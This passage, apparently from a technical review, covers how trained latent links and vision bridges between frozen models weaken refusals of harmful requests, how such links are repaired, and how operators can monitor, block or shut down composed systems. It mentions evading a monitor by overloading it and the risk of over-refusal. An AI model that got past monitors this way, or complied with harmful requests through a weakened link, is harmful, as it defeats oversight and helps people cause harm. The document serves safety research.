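- In the *mixture* system, two small Qwen experts send messages to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which writes the answer.

For the latent versions, they trained only the links, using 1,904 mathematics examples that contained nothing harmful. The links had 27 million to 111 million parameters, about 1% or less of each system's total.

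They then sent the systems 1,133 harmful requests from four benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, the score is the percentage of responses that a classifier judged compliant. The fourth, StrongREJECT, grades how much help each response gives. The harmful compliance column below shows the mean of the four scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Messages | Harmful compliance | MATH500 accuracy | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
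|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | Text | 4.4 | 51.5% | 33.7% | 729 | 2.65 |
| Two-agent | Latent | 31.1 | 65.3% | 35.7% | 511 | 1.96 |
| Sequential | Text | 3.2 | 58.3% | 26.6% | 1,042 | 2.30 |
| Sequential | Latent | 31.7 | 59.5% | 30.2% | 501 | 1.84 |
| Mixture | Text | 12.5 | 80.6% | 34.7% | 1,123 | 8.44 |
| Mixture | Latent | 20.8 | 76.8% | 43.2% | 532 | 3.34 |

The latent version used 30% to 53% fewer tokens, took less time and was more accurate in five of the six comparisons, so a developer who looked only at accuracy, token use and speed would almost always choose it. Those measurements don't show that harmful compliance rose in all three systems.

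In the mixture system, three of the four scores rose, but the StrongREJECT score fell from 18.8 to 11.8. In the two-agent system, text messages made the solver safer than it was alone, when it scored 9.0. One possible reason is that the planner also sees the harmful request and can refuse it in writing, and the solver then reads the refusal. The latent link therefore added 22 points of compliance compared with the solver alone, and 27 compared with text. The final agent's prompt in the safety tests also told it to respond "directly and completely", which may have raised the scores. It is unknown whether much larger models would lose as much safety.

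### How a frozen model stops refusing

Huzaifa and colleagues looked for the cause in the two-agent system, by measuring how likely the solver was to open its response with a refusal:

| What the solver receives besides the request | Probability of a refusal opening | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 9.0 |
| Text from the planner | 0.84 | 4.4 |
| Vectors from an untrained link | 0.94 | 8.5 |
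| Vectors from the trained link | 0.29 | 31.1 |

Refusals became less likely only after the link had learned to help with mathematics. The untrained link did not have this effect, so unfamiliar vectors alone do not explain the drop in refusals.

But the solver could still refuse. When the researchers forced its response to begin with "I", harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 9.6. It fell to 3.7 with "No", to 1.6 with "Sorry", and to zero with a five-token refusal. This fits earlier findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Forcing a refusal is not a defence in itself, because the system would also refuse harmless requests unless something else distinguished them from harmful ones.

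Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that ordinary link training rewards completing the task but not preserving refusals. Training makes every token of a reference solution more probable, including the first few, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem doesn't open with a refusal. A link can therefore reduce its training loss by pushing the solver towards answering in every message, and no training example penalises this when the request is harmful. One published response is consistent with this explanation. When asked how to make money with ransomware, the two-agent system began with "Step 1", the format its planner uses for plans.

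If this explanation is right, a different training objective should do less damage, and it did. The researchers trained new links on the same kind of benign mathematics data with reinforcement learning, which scores the system's own complete responses instead of making it imitate reference solutions. Harmful compliance was 7.9 in the two-agent system, 19.6 in the sequential system and 5.7 in the mixture system. All three were also more accurate on MATH500 than with the ordinary links. The mixture system complied less than its text version, but the sequential system still complied about six times as much as its own. The loss of refusals therefore depends heavily on how developers train a link and is not a fixed result of using latent messages.

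### Repairing the links

Training the links for harmful behaviour raised compliance much further. Huzaifa and colleagues then tried to repair nine compromised systems, three of each arrangement, by retraining only the links. They used reinforcement learning again, alternating between harmful requests and mathematics questions. For a harmful request $q$ and a response $y$, the reward was

$$R_{\text{safe}}(q,y) = \left[-C_{\text{comp}}(y) - J(q,y) + C_{\text{script}}(y)\right] g(y)$$

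$C_{\text{comp}}$ is 0 if the response opens with a common refusal phrase and 1 otherwise. $J$ is a grader's score from 0 to 1 for how fully the response complies. $C_{\text{script}}$ is the share of letters in Latin script, used to discourage gibberish, and $g$ shrinks the reward for very short responses. A clear refusal of normal length gets a reward of about 1, and a fully compliant response gets about −1. The grader also detects responses that open with a refusal and then comply. For mathematics questions, the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

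The repair lowered mean harmful compliance across the nine systems from 70.3 to 4.8, and every repaired system complied less than the version with ordinary benign links. Average accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.4% to 67.4%, about the same as the 67.2% with benign links. However, the three systems that the researchers had compromised through reinforcement learning had kept their mathematical ability, and the repair lowered their MATH500 accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31.6% to 33.6%, still short of the original 36.4%.

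Part of the safety gain could come from overlap between the repair and the tests. The repair used harmful requests from AdvBench, one of the four benchmarks, and its reward used the grader that scores StrongREJECT, another of the four. But on the other two benchmarks, which use their own requests and a different grader, average compliance fell from 70.8 to 5.1. More seriously, none of the tests measured how often the repaired systems refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A reward for refusal phrases could easily make a system overcautious, and mathematics and science questions would not reveal this.

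Someone who can alter the bridge can undo the whole system's safety behaviour without changing the frozen models, so an auditor who compared those models with their certified copies would find no difference. An operator therefore needs to protect the bridge's weights and training data as carefully as the models themselves. The bridge is also small enough to fix with little compute. Each training run in these experiments used a single data-centre GPU, and the repair didn't require access to the language models' safety training.

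Other work suggests that safety can be added from outside a frozen model. *Sysformer* (2025) attached a small trained module that adapts the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's request. The module widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts by up to 50%. It increased refusals of harmful prompts in models with little safety training, and mainly reduced refusals of harmless prompts in models that already refused most harmful ones.

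### Do refusals carry over to images?

Vision-language models provide more evidence, but most of it comes from systems whose language model was fine-tuned after the image encoder was attached. A frozen language model behind a bridge like LLaVA's is still the original model when there is no image, so it refuses the same text requests. A fine-tuned model may lose some of those refusals, and in either design they may fail once the user adds an image.

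Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a model's safety training even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed unsafe text and images from LLaVA's training data and used the rest to adapt Llama-2 Chat, a language model with extensive safety training. The success rate of text attacks rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On benchmarks with images, 96.2% of attacks succeeded.

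Lee and colleagues then repeated the adaptation with the language model's middle layers frozen, which earlier work had linked to refusals. This preserved more refusals of text requests but brought only modest gains with images. The researchers attribute the difference to the original safety training, which was largely about text. If so, freezing the whole language model would not be enough to make it safe with images either.

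A second round of fine-tuning on safety examples cut the success rate of both text and image attacks to 0.7%. But the model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 19.6%. The repaired links of Huzaifa and colleagues also need to be tested for refusals of harmless questions.

The bridge itself accounts for some of the loss. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) studied the first stage of training, when only the projector is trained. After this stage, LLaVA's visual tokens were more than 30 times as far from word embeddings as word embeddings were from each other. Among a handful of models, those with a larger gap between images and text at that point also gave more unsafe responses once training was complete.

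To reduce the gap, Yang and colleagues added a term to the projector's usual captioning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert f_a^v - f_b^t\rVert^2$$

Here $f_a^v$ is one of $m$ visual tokens, $f_b^t$ is one of the caption's $n$ word embeddings, and $\alpha$ keeps the two terms at a similar scale. The added term, which uses no safety examples, pulls visual tokens towards the region of word embeddings, where the language model's safety training took place.

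Given 750 harmful prompts as text only, Vicuna responded unsafely to 26.1%. LLaVA responded unsafely to 68.3% of the same prompts when they came with related photographs, and the new projector training reduced this to 52.0%. The training also reduced MiniGPT-4's average unsafe rate across three kinds of image from 54.4% to 30.1%. It barely helped LLaVA when the harmful request was written inside the image, where the unsafe rate went from 59.0% to 58.8%.

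These figures show that the way developers train a bridge affects safety, but they don't isolate that effect when the language model stays frozen. Yang and colleagues measured safety only after a later fine-tuning stage, which they describe as updating all the parts.

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much images affect refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten vision-language models and concluded that refusals depend mainly on the text of the request. When the request asked for the steps of an activity shown in a harmful picture but didn't name the activity, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%. They ranged from 62% to 100% when the image contained harmful text instead.

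Li and colleagues also found that an average of 88 neurons per model accounted for much of the refusal behaviour. Silencing them lowered refusals of openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points. The researchers found only zero to nine similar neurons per model that respond to harmful pictures, and silencing these made almost no difference. The pattern was the same in six models made by adding an encoder to a language model and in four that their developers released as natively multimodal.

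Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, dispute the claim that images matter little. They added a plain white picture to requests that never mention an image and measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones, its refusal threshold is

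$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily. For Qwen3-VL-2B, adding the white picture raised $H$ from 90.1% to 96.8% and $F$ from 40.0% to 74.1%, which lowered $c$ from about −0.52 to −1.25.

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings, while neutral text of similar length usually did not.

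The two studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their results. Li and colleagues chose harmful requests that models consistently refuse as text, so many scores were already close to 100% and had little room to rise. They also found that Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter when given any image. Together, the studies suggest that the presence of an image often affects refusals more than its content does.

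As with latent links between language models, the vectors added by an image can change how a response begins even if the model has processed the harmful request normally. Zhang and colleagues placed the image after the request, where it could not affect how the models processed the request's own tokens, and refusals still changed. In three of the five models they examined internally, a known refusal signal had shifted before the model wrote its first word.

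None of this replaces a direct test of refusals in a fully frozen language model with a trained visual bridge, and such a test is becoming more relevant. Developers of most current vision-language models train both parts together, but *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters, through a projector with 50 million. Researchers could send that system the same harmful and harmless requests with no image, a blank image and a photograph, then compare the responses.

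If such a system refused less often when given images, the projector would be a sensible place to start the repair. *SPA-VL* (2024) compared safety training the language model alone with training both it and the projector. Training both gave better results on tests with images and made little difference on text. The language model was not frozen in either case, so it is still unclear how much retraining the projector alone would achieve.

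### Certifying the parts separately

Testing the parts of the two-agent system separately would have missed the failure. The solver refused most harmful requests when it worked alone, and the link improved its answers to mathematics questions. The failure appeared only when the solver received a harmful request together with a message from the trained link.

*CAGE* (2026) describes the same kind of gap in agents that use tools, where an action can pass two separate safety checks and still be unsafe if both of the changes they test for happen at once. As an invented example, suppose an action is safe as long as a measured value is no higher than 10. The current value is 6, but measurement error could raise it by 2, and a change in conditions could lower the safe limit by 3. The action passes both checks, because 8 is below the original limit of 10 and 6 is below the lowered limit of 7. If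 both changes happen together, the value is 8 and the limit is 7, so the action is unsafe.

Two formal results show that better tests of individual parts cannot remove this problem in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a rule that certifies agents one at a time and treats a pair as safe exactly when both members are certified. Suppose that agent A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, but A1 is unsafe with B1, perhaps because each holds half of a dangerous set of instructions. To classify the two safe pairs correctly, any such rule must certify all four agents, but it then wrongly treats A1 and B1 as a safe pair.

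*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that combine their capabilities. In its smallest example, two agents have one capability each, and pooling them makes a third, forbidden capability available. Both proofs show that safe parts can form unsafe combinations, but not how common such combinations are, so the experiments on links are better evidence about real systems.

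*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a practical example. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combined messages as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to that crisis. The remark about a stressful moment becomes a formal report, even though each component may have done what its developer intended.

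Neumann and Singh argue that current audits concentrate on the two ends of such a chain. Tests of the underlying model leave out the components around it, while tests of the finished application can show that something went wrong but often not which interaction caused it. The cause is hard to find because the components' effects on each other are hard to separate, each company sees only the parts it controls, and the set of active components can change from one request to the next. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments of their own.

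The cause of lost refusals is easier to find when the link between the models is known. Huzaifa and colleagues traced the lost refusals to link training by testing the same solver alone, with text, with an untrained link and with a trained link. This comparison is much harder when different companies own the parts and none of them can run the whole system.

A certificate for a frozen model should therefore state the kinds of input it covers. Testing each model separately is still useful because it helps developers rule out a bad component with little effort and see how the model behaves when no message arrives. But developers should also test the assembled system with each new version of a bridge, using harmful requests as well as the tasks the bridge was trained for.

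Having to test each combination weakens one of the main attractions of building from interchangeable parts. Certifying ten image encoders and ten language models separately would take 20 certificates, but they can form 100 pairs, and each pair has its own bridge to test.

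## Switching off or restricting a system at its bridge

If an assembled system fails its safety tests, its operator can retrain the bridge or close it. Closing it works well for some purposes and badly for others. Suppose a planner sends latent messages to a solver, and the solver can send emails and run code. The operator might want to:

- block one message that a monitor has flagged, and let later messages through
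- remove one capability, such as expertise in virology, and keep the others
- restore the solver to the version that existed before anyone attached the planner
- stop the whole system, so that it takes no further action

A bridge can block a message if it holds the message until a check has finished. Switching off the bridge restores the earlier solver exactly, provided the solver's weights never changed. This removes a capability only if the solver lacks that capability itself and has no other way to get it. It doesn't stop the whole system, because the solver can keep using its tools after the messages stop.

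### Restoring the earlier model

Flamingo's gates can return the system exactly to the original language model. Each layer that Alayrac and colleagues inserted adds its output, multiplied by $\tanh(\alpha)$, to the language model's internal state. Suppose one number in that state is 2.0 and the inserted layer outputs 0.5 for it. With $\alpha = 1$, the gate multiplies 0.5 by 0.76, and the result is 2.38. With $\alpha = 0$, the gate multiplies it by zero, and the result is 2.0, whatever the picture shows. If every gate is at zero, each frozen layer receives exactly what it would have received in the original language model, so the system gives the same probabilities for the same text.

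Alayrac and colleagues used the gates to make training more stable. Without them, the smallest Flamingo's overall score fell by 4.2%. They describe Flamingo as matching the original language model at the start of training, when the gates are set to zero. Setting the gates to zero after training would restore that match, because the language model's weights never change.

An operator who wants the original model back has to close all the gates, since a single open one still lets visual information in. Closing them halfway produces a model that is neither the original nor the trained Flamingo, so its behavior isn't guaranteed to match either. If the gates close in the middle of a conversation, the operator also has to clear the KV cache, because the stored keys and values for earlier words still contain information from the picture. Any description the model has already written also remains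 in the text.

A jointly trained model has no such setting. Training overwrites the old weights, so a developer can restore the earlier model only by loading a saved copy. This works as well as closing a gate but is slower. A model trained on images and text from the start has no earlier text-only version to load.

Other systems use the same design. *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (2023) describes its predecessor, LLaMA-Adapter, which froze all of the language model LLaMA and added 1.2 million parameters behind a gate that also starts at zero. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* recommends freezing the language model as a practical way to add vision to text-only models already in use. Removing the adapter from such a model leaves the text-only version, which its developer has already tested.

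Removing the adapters from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision may also restore the original text model. According to *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025), the model adds an image encoder and adapters to a pretrained Llama 3.1 text model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the adapter design, which follows Flamingo and places a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. In the 405-billion-parameter version, these layers add about 100 billion parameters, so the part to switch off isn't always small. Removing them restores the text model only if the language layers stayed frozen throughout training. Anyone can check this by comparing the released weights of the two models.

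### Removing one capability

Removing a capability is harder than restoring an old version, because the operator wants to keep all the others. The best measurements of such removal come from language models with removable parts. These parts sit inside a single model instead of between two, but switching off a part has the same effect as closing a gate, because its output no longer reaches the rest of the network.

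In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model from parts that different data owners could train separately. Each owner starts with a public model of seven billion parameters, copies its feed-forward layers and trains the copy on private data while the public model stays frozen. The copies become *experts*, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and the matching row of the router. This removes the dataset's influence because no other expert has learned from it.

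Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks. But the public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system, even though Shi and colleagues had excluded news articles from its training data. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the full system 48.5. Removing every expert would therefore take away most of the system's mathematical ability but little of its ability to write news.

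Developers can also create a removable part within a single training run. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that controls which weights learn from which examples, by masking gradients according to the data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it. In simplified form, an example $z$ changes each weight $\theta_j$ by

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

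where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and the mask $m_j(z)$ is 0 or 1. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and set aside a few weights in every layer for biology. For biology articles, the mask was 1 for those weights and 0 for all others. For some of the other articles, they switched the biology weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles went through ordinary training. Afterwards, they set the biology weights to zero.

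One test of how firmly the knowledge had gone was how much fine-tuning on biology the model needed before it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. It needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, which is about two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed only 50 steps. A model trained without articles on biology or related subjects also needed 350. The method under test used about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

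The method also worked when some labels were missing. In a smaller experiment, the removable weights were for Spanish, and 144 million tokens of Spanish text had no label. After those weights were removed, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the removable weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

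### How much goes and how much returns

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own small module in every layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, which is always on, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the operator allows module $i$ and 0 otherwise. Four modules give 16 possible combinations of capabilities from a single model.

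They report results as *compute ratios*. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. They first tested the method on children's stories, with four topics as the removable capabilities:

| Method | Core topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
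| Separate models trained without the topics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Small adapters on a frozen core | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Removing a module was about as effective as never training on the topic. Unlearning after training seemed fairly effective, but a short round of fine-tuning restored almost everything. Removal can only take away what is specific to a topic. Stories on different topics share much of their language, so even a model never trained on a topic scored 0.78 on it.

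In larger models, more of what a model learns about a subject is specific to that subject. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module was more effective in larger models, and the removed knowledge was harder to recover with a fixed amount of fine-tuning data. The models had no instruction tuning or safety training, either of which might strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with dangerous tasks.

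The adapters in the table are the closest match to a composed system, because they attach to a core that stays frozen. In the 800-million-parameter model, they did about as well as the modules, but performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once, while modules combined without loss. Detaching an adapter also can't remove anything the frozen core already knew. When half the training data had no labels, some of the restricted material went into the core's training, and the ratio for removed subjects was then 0.85 with adapters, compared with 0.60 with modules. This limit applies to most composed systems, because their developers usually start with models that somebody else trained.

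### What the rest of the system can make up for

The remaining parts may hold the same information or be able to work it out. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan studied this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), using a one-billion-parameter model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 neurons are always on. Each article also switches on 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. To make the model forget an article, the operator stops using its 100 neurons and uses those of the most similar article instead.

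Most facts that appeared only in the forgotten article disappeared. Facts that also appeared elsewhere remained, as did some that the model could infer from related material. A model retrained without the article could predict those facts too, so their survival doesn't indicate a fault in the method. This is the right result for honouring a copyright request, but an operator who wants to remove a dangerous capability has to find every source that supports it.

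Ghosal and colleagues also removed the Harry Potter books from a second model. When they fine-tuned it on part of the books, it relearned them at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

Information can also be stored outside the part meant to hold it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested a model with an external memory for facts. Disabling the memory removed most of the model's factual recall, but what the paper calls a "non-trivial minority" of the facts remained in the rest of the network. A related model with no external memory recalled 99.8% of the facts, so such a network can store nearly all of them in its own weights and does not have to rely on the removable memory.

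A network can also come to depend on its removable parts. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a module was on for every batch of core training data. When they switched all the modules off, the compute ratio on the core topics was 0.79, compared with about 0.93 when modules had been on only some of the time during training. A frozen receiver can't develop this dependence while the bridge trains, but it can still do badly if the operator replaces its messages with zeros instead of leaving them out.

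A frozen receiver also cannot learn a replacement for the missing messages, but it can if it is later trained. When Serra and colleagues blocked the main route for visual information in a jointly trained model and then fine-tuned the model, the information moved to other tokens. An operator who closes a bridge and then trains the receiver further should therefore test again for the removed capability.

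The receiver may also get the information without any training. Shilov and colleagues expect that their model could use removed knowledge again if someone put it in the prompt. A system that can search the web could add that knowledge to its own prompt. Closing a bridge to a virology model, for example, would not stop the receiver from finding and reading virology papers.

### Holding a message until the check is done

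Blocking a message requires the receiver to wait. If the sender takes time $T_s$, the check $T_c$ and the receiver $T_r$, the total is

$$T_s + T_c + T_r$$

The latent systems that Huzaifa and colleagues tested give an idea of how long a check can take. In their two-agent system, latent messages saved 0.69 seconds per request compared with text, so a longer check would make the latent version slower than unchecked text. The three-agent chain saved only 0.46 seconds and has two links, which leaves 0.23 seconds for each check. The two-expert system saved 5.1 seconds, enough for a fairly large model to examine the messages.

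A small probe easily fits within these limits, but a language model that answers many questions about each message may not. Using the language model only when the probe is uncertain, as Kramár and colleagues did, keeps the average delay short. Suppose the probe takes 0.01 seconds and refers 5% of messages to a language model that takes 2 seconds. The average delay is $0.01 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.11$ seconds, although a referred message waits about 2 seconds.

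The receiver can also start work while the check is running, as long as the system holds back its output. The total then falls to

$$T_s + \max(T_c, T_r)$$

Letting the receiver start before the check finishes is safe only if its work has no outside effects until then. If the receiver only writes an answer, the system can discard it. But a receiver that calls tools may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time the check finds a problem, so its tool calls must wait until the check finishes.

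Delays from checking messages also add up when messages are frequent. A vision-language model like LLaVA needs one check per picture, while agents that exchange messages at every step need one per step. In a moving vehicle, waiting can be dangerous, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Blocking a message from the car's sensors also leaves the planner with old information. The car therefore needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down.

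The operator also has to decide what happens when a check takes too long. If the bridge delivers the message anyway, an attacker can get past the monitor by overloading it. If the bridge withholds the message, the same attack can halt the system. Withholding is usually safer when the receiver can send emails or run code, provided the receiver can stop halfway through a task without doing damage.

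### Stopping a system that has tools

Closing the bridge between the planner and the solver stops new messages from the planner. But the solver still has the user's request, the messages it received earlier and its access to email and code, so it may carry on with the plan it already has. Programs it started will keep running, and the planner may have its own tools.

To stop the whole system, the operator has to act where it affects the outside world, by withdrawing its passwords and access keys, ending its programs and blocking its network connections. These measures work the same way on an end-to-end model, so a bridge offers no advantage here. Cutting the bridge may not safely stop even a receiver that depends entirely on it. If someone cut off the two numbers TaxiNet sends to its steering controller, the aircraft would keep rolling until something applied the brakes.

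A bridge is more useful for shutting down a system if a simple program controls all the tools and acts only on fresh, approved messages. When the messages stop, the program takes no new actions. Most of the safety then comes from requiring a new approval for each action, and designers could apply the same requirement to the output of an end-to-end model.

No one appears to have tested whether closing a learned bridge stops an agent that is pursuing a goal. The removal experiments above used models that predict text, without tools or a task to complete. A direct test would give two connected models a long task, close the bridge halfway through and record what the receiver does next. It might stop, continue with the messages it already has, or get what it needs from a shared file or a web search. Repeating the test with the bridge open and the receiver's tools withdrawn would help show whether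 closing the bridge adds anything to withdrawing tools.

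## What freezing the parts costs in performance

Closing the bridge restores the original receiver only if the receiver has been kept frozen, but freezing it may make the whole system less capable. The bridge may lose some of the sender's information, and two models that never trained together may work poorly together. However, freezing often saves money on training and running the system.

Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models, because developers have built them both with and without frozen parts. Among other interfaces, latent links between language models were faster than text and usually more accurate, but one bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with typed fields.

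### Information lost at the bridge

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a bridge does to an image by comparing the vectors that enter and leave it. It covers LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One of their measures looks at which images count as similar. For an image $x$ in a large collection, they list the $k$ images whose vectors are closest to it before the bridge, $N_{\text{before}}$, and the $k$ closest after it, $N_{\text{after}}$. The overlap is

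$$R(x,k) = \frac{\lvert N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)\rvert}{k}$$

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.67. For LLaVA and Idefics2, 40% to 60% of the neighbours changed, compared with nearly 90% for Qwen2.5-VL.

A bridge can change which images are closest to each other without losing information. Suppose an encoder places three images at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second image is closest to the first. A bridge that triples the first coordinate moves the second image to (3, 0), which makes the third image the closest, but dividing the first coordinate by three recovers the original positions. LLaVA's bridge outputs more numbers per vector than it takes in, so it has room to keep everything. Idefics2's bridge has to compress, because it outputs only 40% as many numbers as it takes in.

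A vector's new neighbours after the bridge can be better matches than its old ones. Li and colleagues searched for similar photographs of birds using the vectors from before and after the bridge, and measured how often a match appeared in the first five results. The rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2, but rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers suspect the difference is partly because Qwen2.5-VL's encoder kept training as part of the larger system, while LLaVA's stayed frozen.

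Their other measure shows where in a picture the details become hard to recover. They trained a network $f$ to reconstruct the encoder's vector $z_p$ for each patch $p$ from the bridge's output $m$, and recorded the error

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \lVert z_p - f(m)_p \rVert^2$$

They then used questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, in a dataset that marks the part of each photograph containing the answer. LLaVA was wrong more often when the error was high in that part, but not when it was high elsewhere. In one example, the user asked for the fifth number in a photograph, and LLaVA answered "18" instead of 8. The patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. Idefics2 was wrong more often when the error was high anywhere in the photograph, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link between high error and wrong answers.

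These links are real but mostly weak. The correlation between an image's reconstruction error and the quality of its caption was −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2. The error also depends on the network that does the reconstructing. With the same LLaVA bridge and photographs, the average error was 0.050 for a small network and 0.237 for a transformer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the loss comes from the bridge and how much from the reconstruction network. A safer conclusion is that some details are hard to extract after the bridge. A frozen receiver may also have difficulty extracting them, and it can't learn to do better.

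There is stronger evidence that visual knowledge is lost somewhere between the encoder and the answer. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) asked models to tell apart similar kinds of flowers, pets, foods and other objects, with five options per question. The vision-language model Molmo scored 68.4%, while its image encoder alone scored 86.7% by choosing the label that best matched the picture. Qwen2-VL, the best model they tested, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. Neither model had a frozen language model, so joint training doesn't remove this gap, although enough joint training may shrink it.

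### Training the language model as well

Ghosh and colleagues also measured what a system gains when the language model trains together with the bridge. They built systems like LLaVA from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and a strong image encoder. In some, only the bridge trained on image captions. In others, the bridge trained alone for the first 20% of the steps and together with the language model for the rest. They tried this with two sets of captions, one taken from the web and one written by people in more detail:

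| Captions | What trained on them | Telling similar things apart | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Bridge only | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Web | Bridge and language model | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Detailed | Bridge only | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Detailed | Bridge and language model | 72.3% | 49.4% |

Training the language model added more than five points on the recognition tests and almost nothing on the general ones. Switching to a better image encoder similarly added 5.0 points on the recognition tests and 1.2 on the general ones. A developer who tested a frozen system only with general questions could miss this loss in performance. The loss would matter to someone who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, because the system can't apply its knowledge of poisons until it has identified the species.

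The comparison probably understates the cost of freezing. Instruction training updated the language model in every system after the caption stage, so none was frozen throughout. The caption sets were also small, with fewer than a million images each. Qwen2-VL, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 87.9% on the recognition tests.

Freezing the image encoder can also hurt performance. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that turns text, images and sound into vectors for search. The paper reports that training the image encoder greatly improved the results, even though the encoder was already strong. It also reports that freezing a text-only language model seems to limit how well it handles other kinds of input. For models that answer questions in words, the paper describes the evidence on freezing the encoder as mixed.

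### A frozen model with 743 billion parameters

Experiments with small models may exaggerate the performance loss from freezing, since a more capable language model might make better use of the bridge's output. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* tested this with the text-only model GLM-5.2. The researchers connected it to an image encoder of about 400 million parameters from another model, Kimi K2.6, and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them. They did the same with Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters.

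They used two benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects. BLINK tests more basic visual skills, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. Because a language model can often guess an answer from the question alone, they ran every test with and without the images:

| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 without images | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron without images | Nemotron with images |
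|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

A small bridge can give a very large frozen model a useful amount of vision. The paper reports no scores for jointly trained models on these tests, so it is unknown how far the result falls short of joint training. Kimi K2.6 would be an informative comparison because it uses the same encoder.

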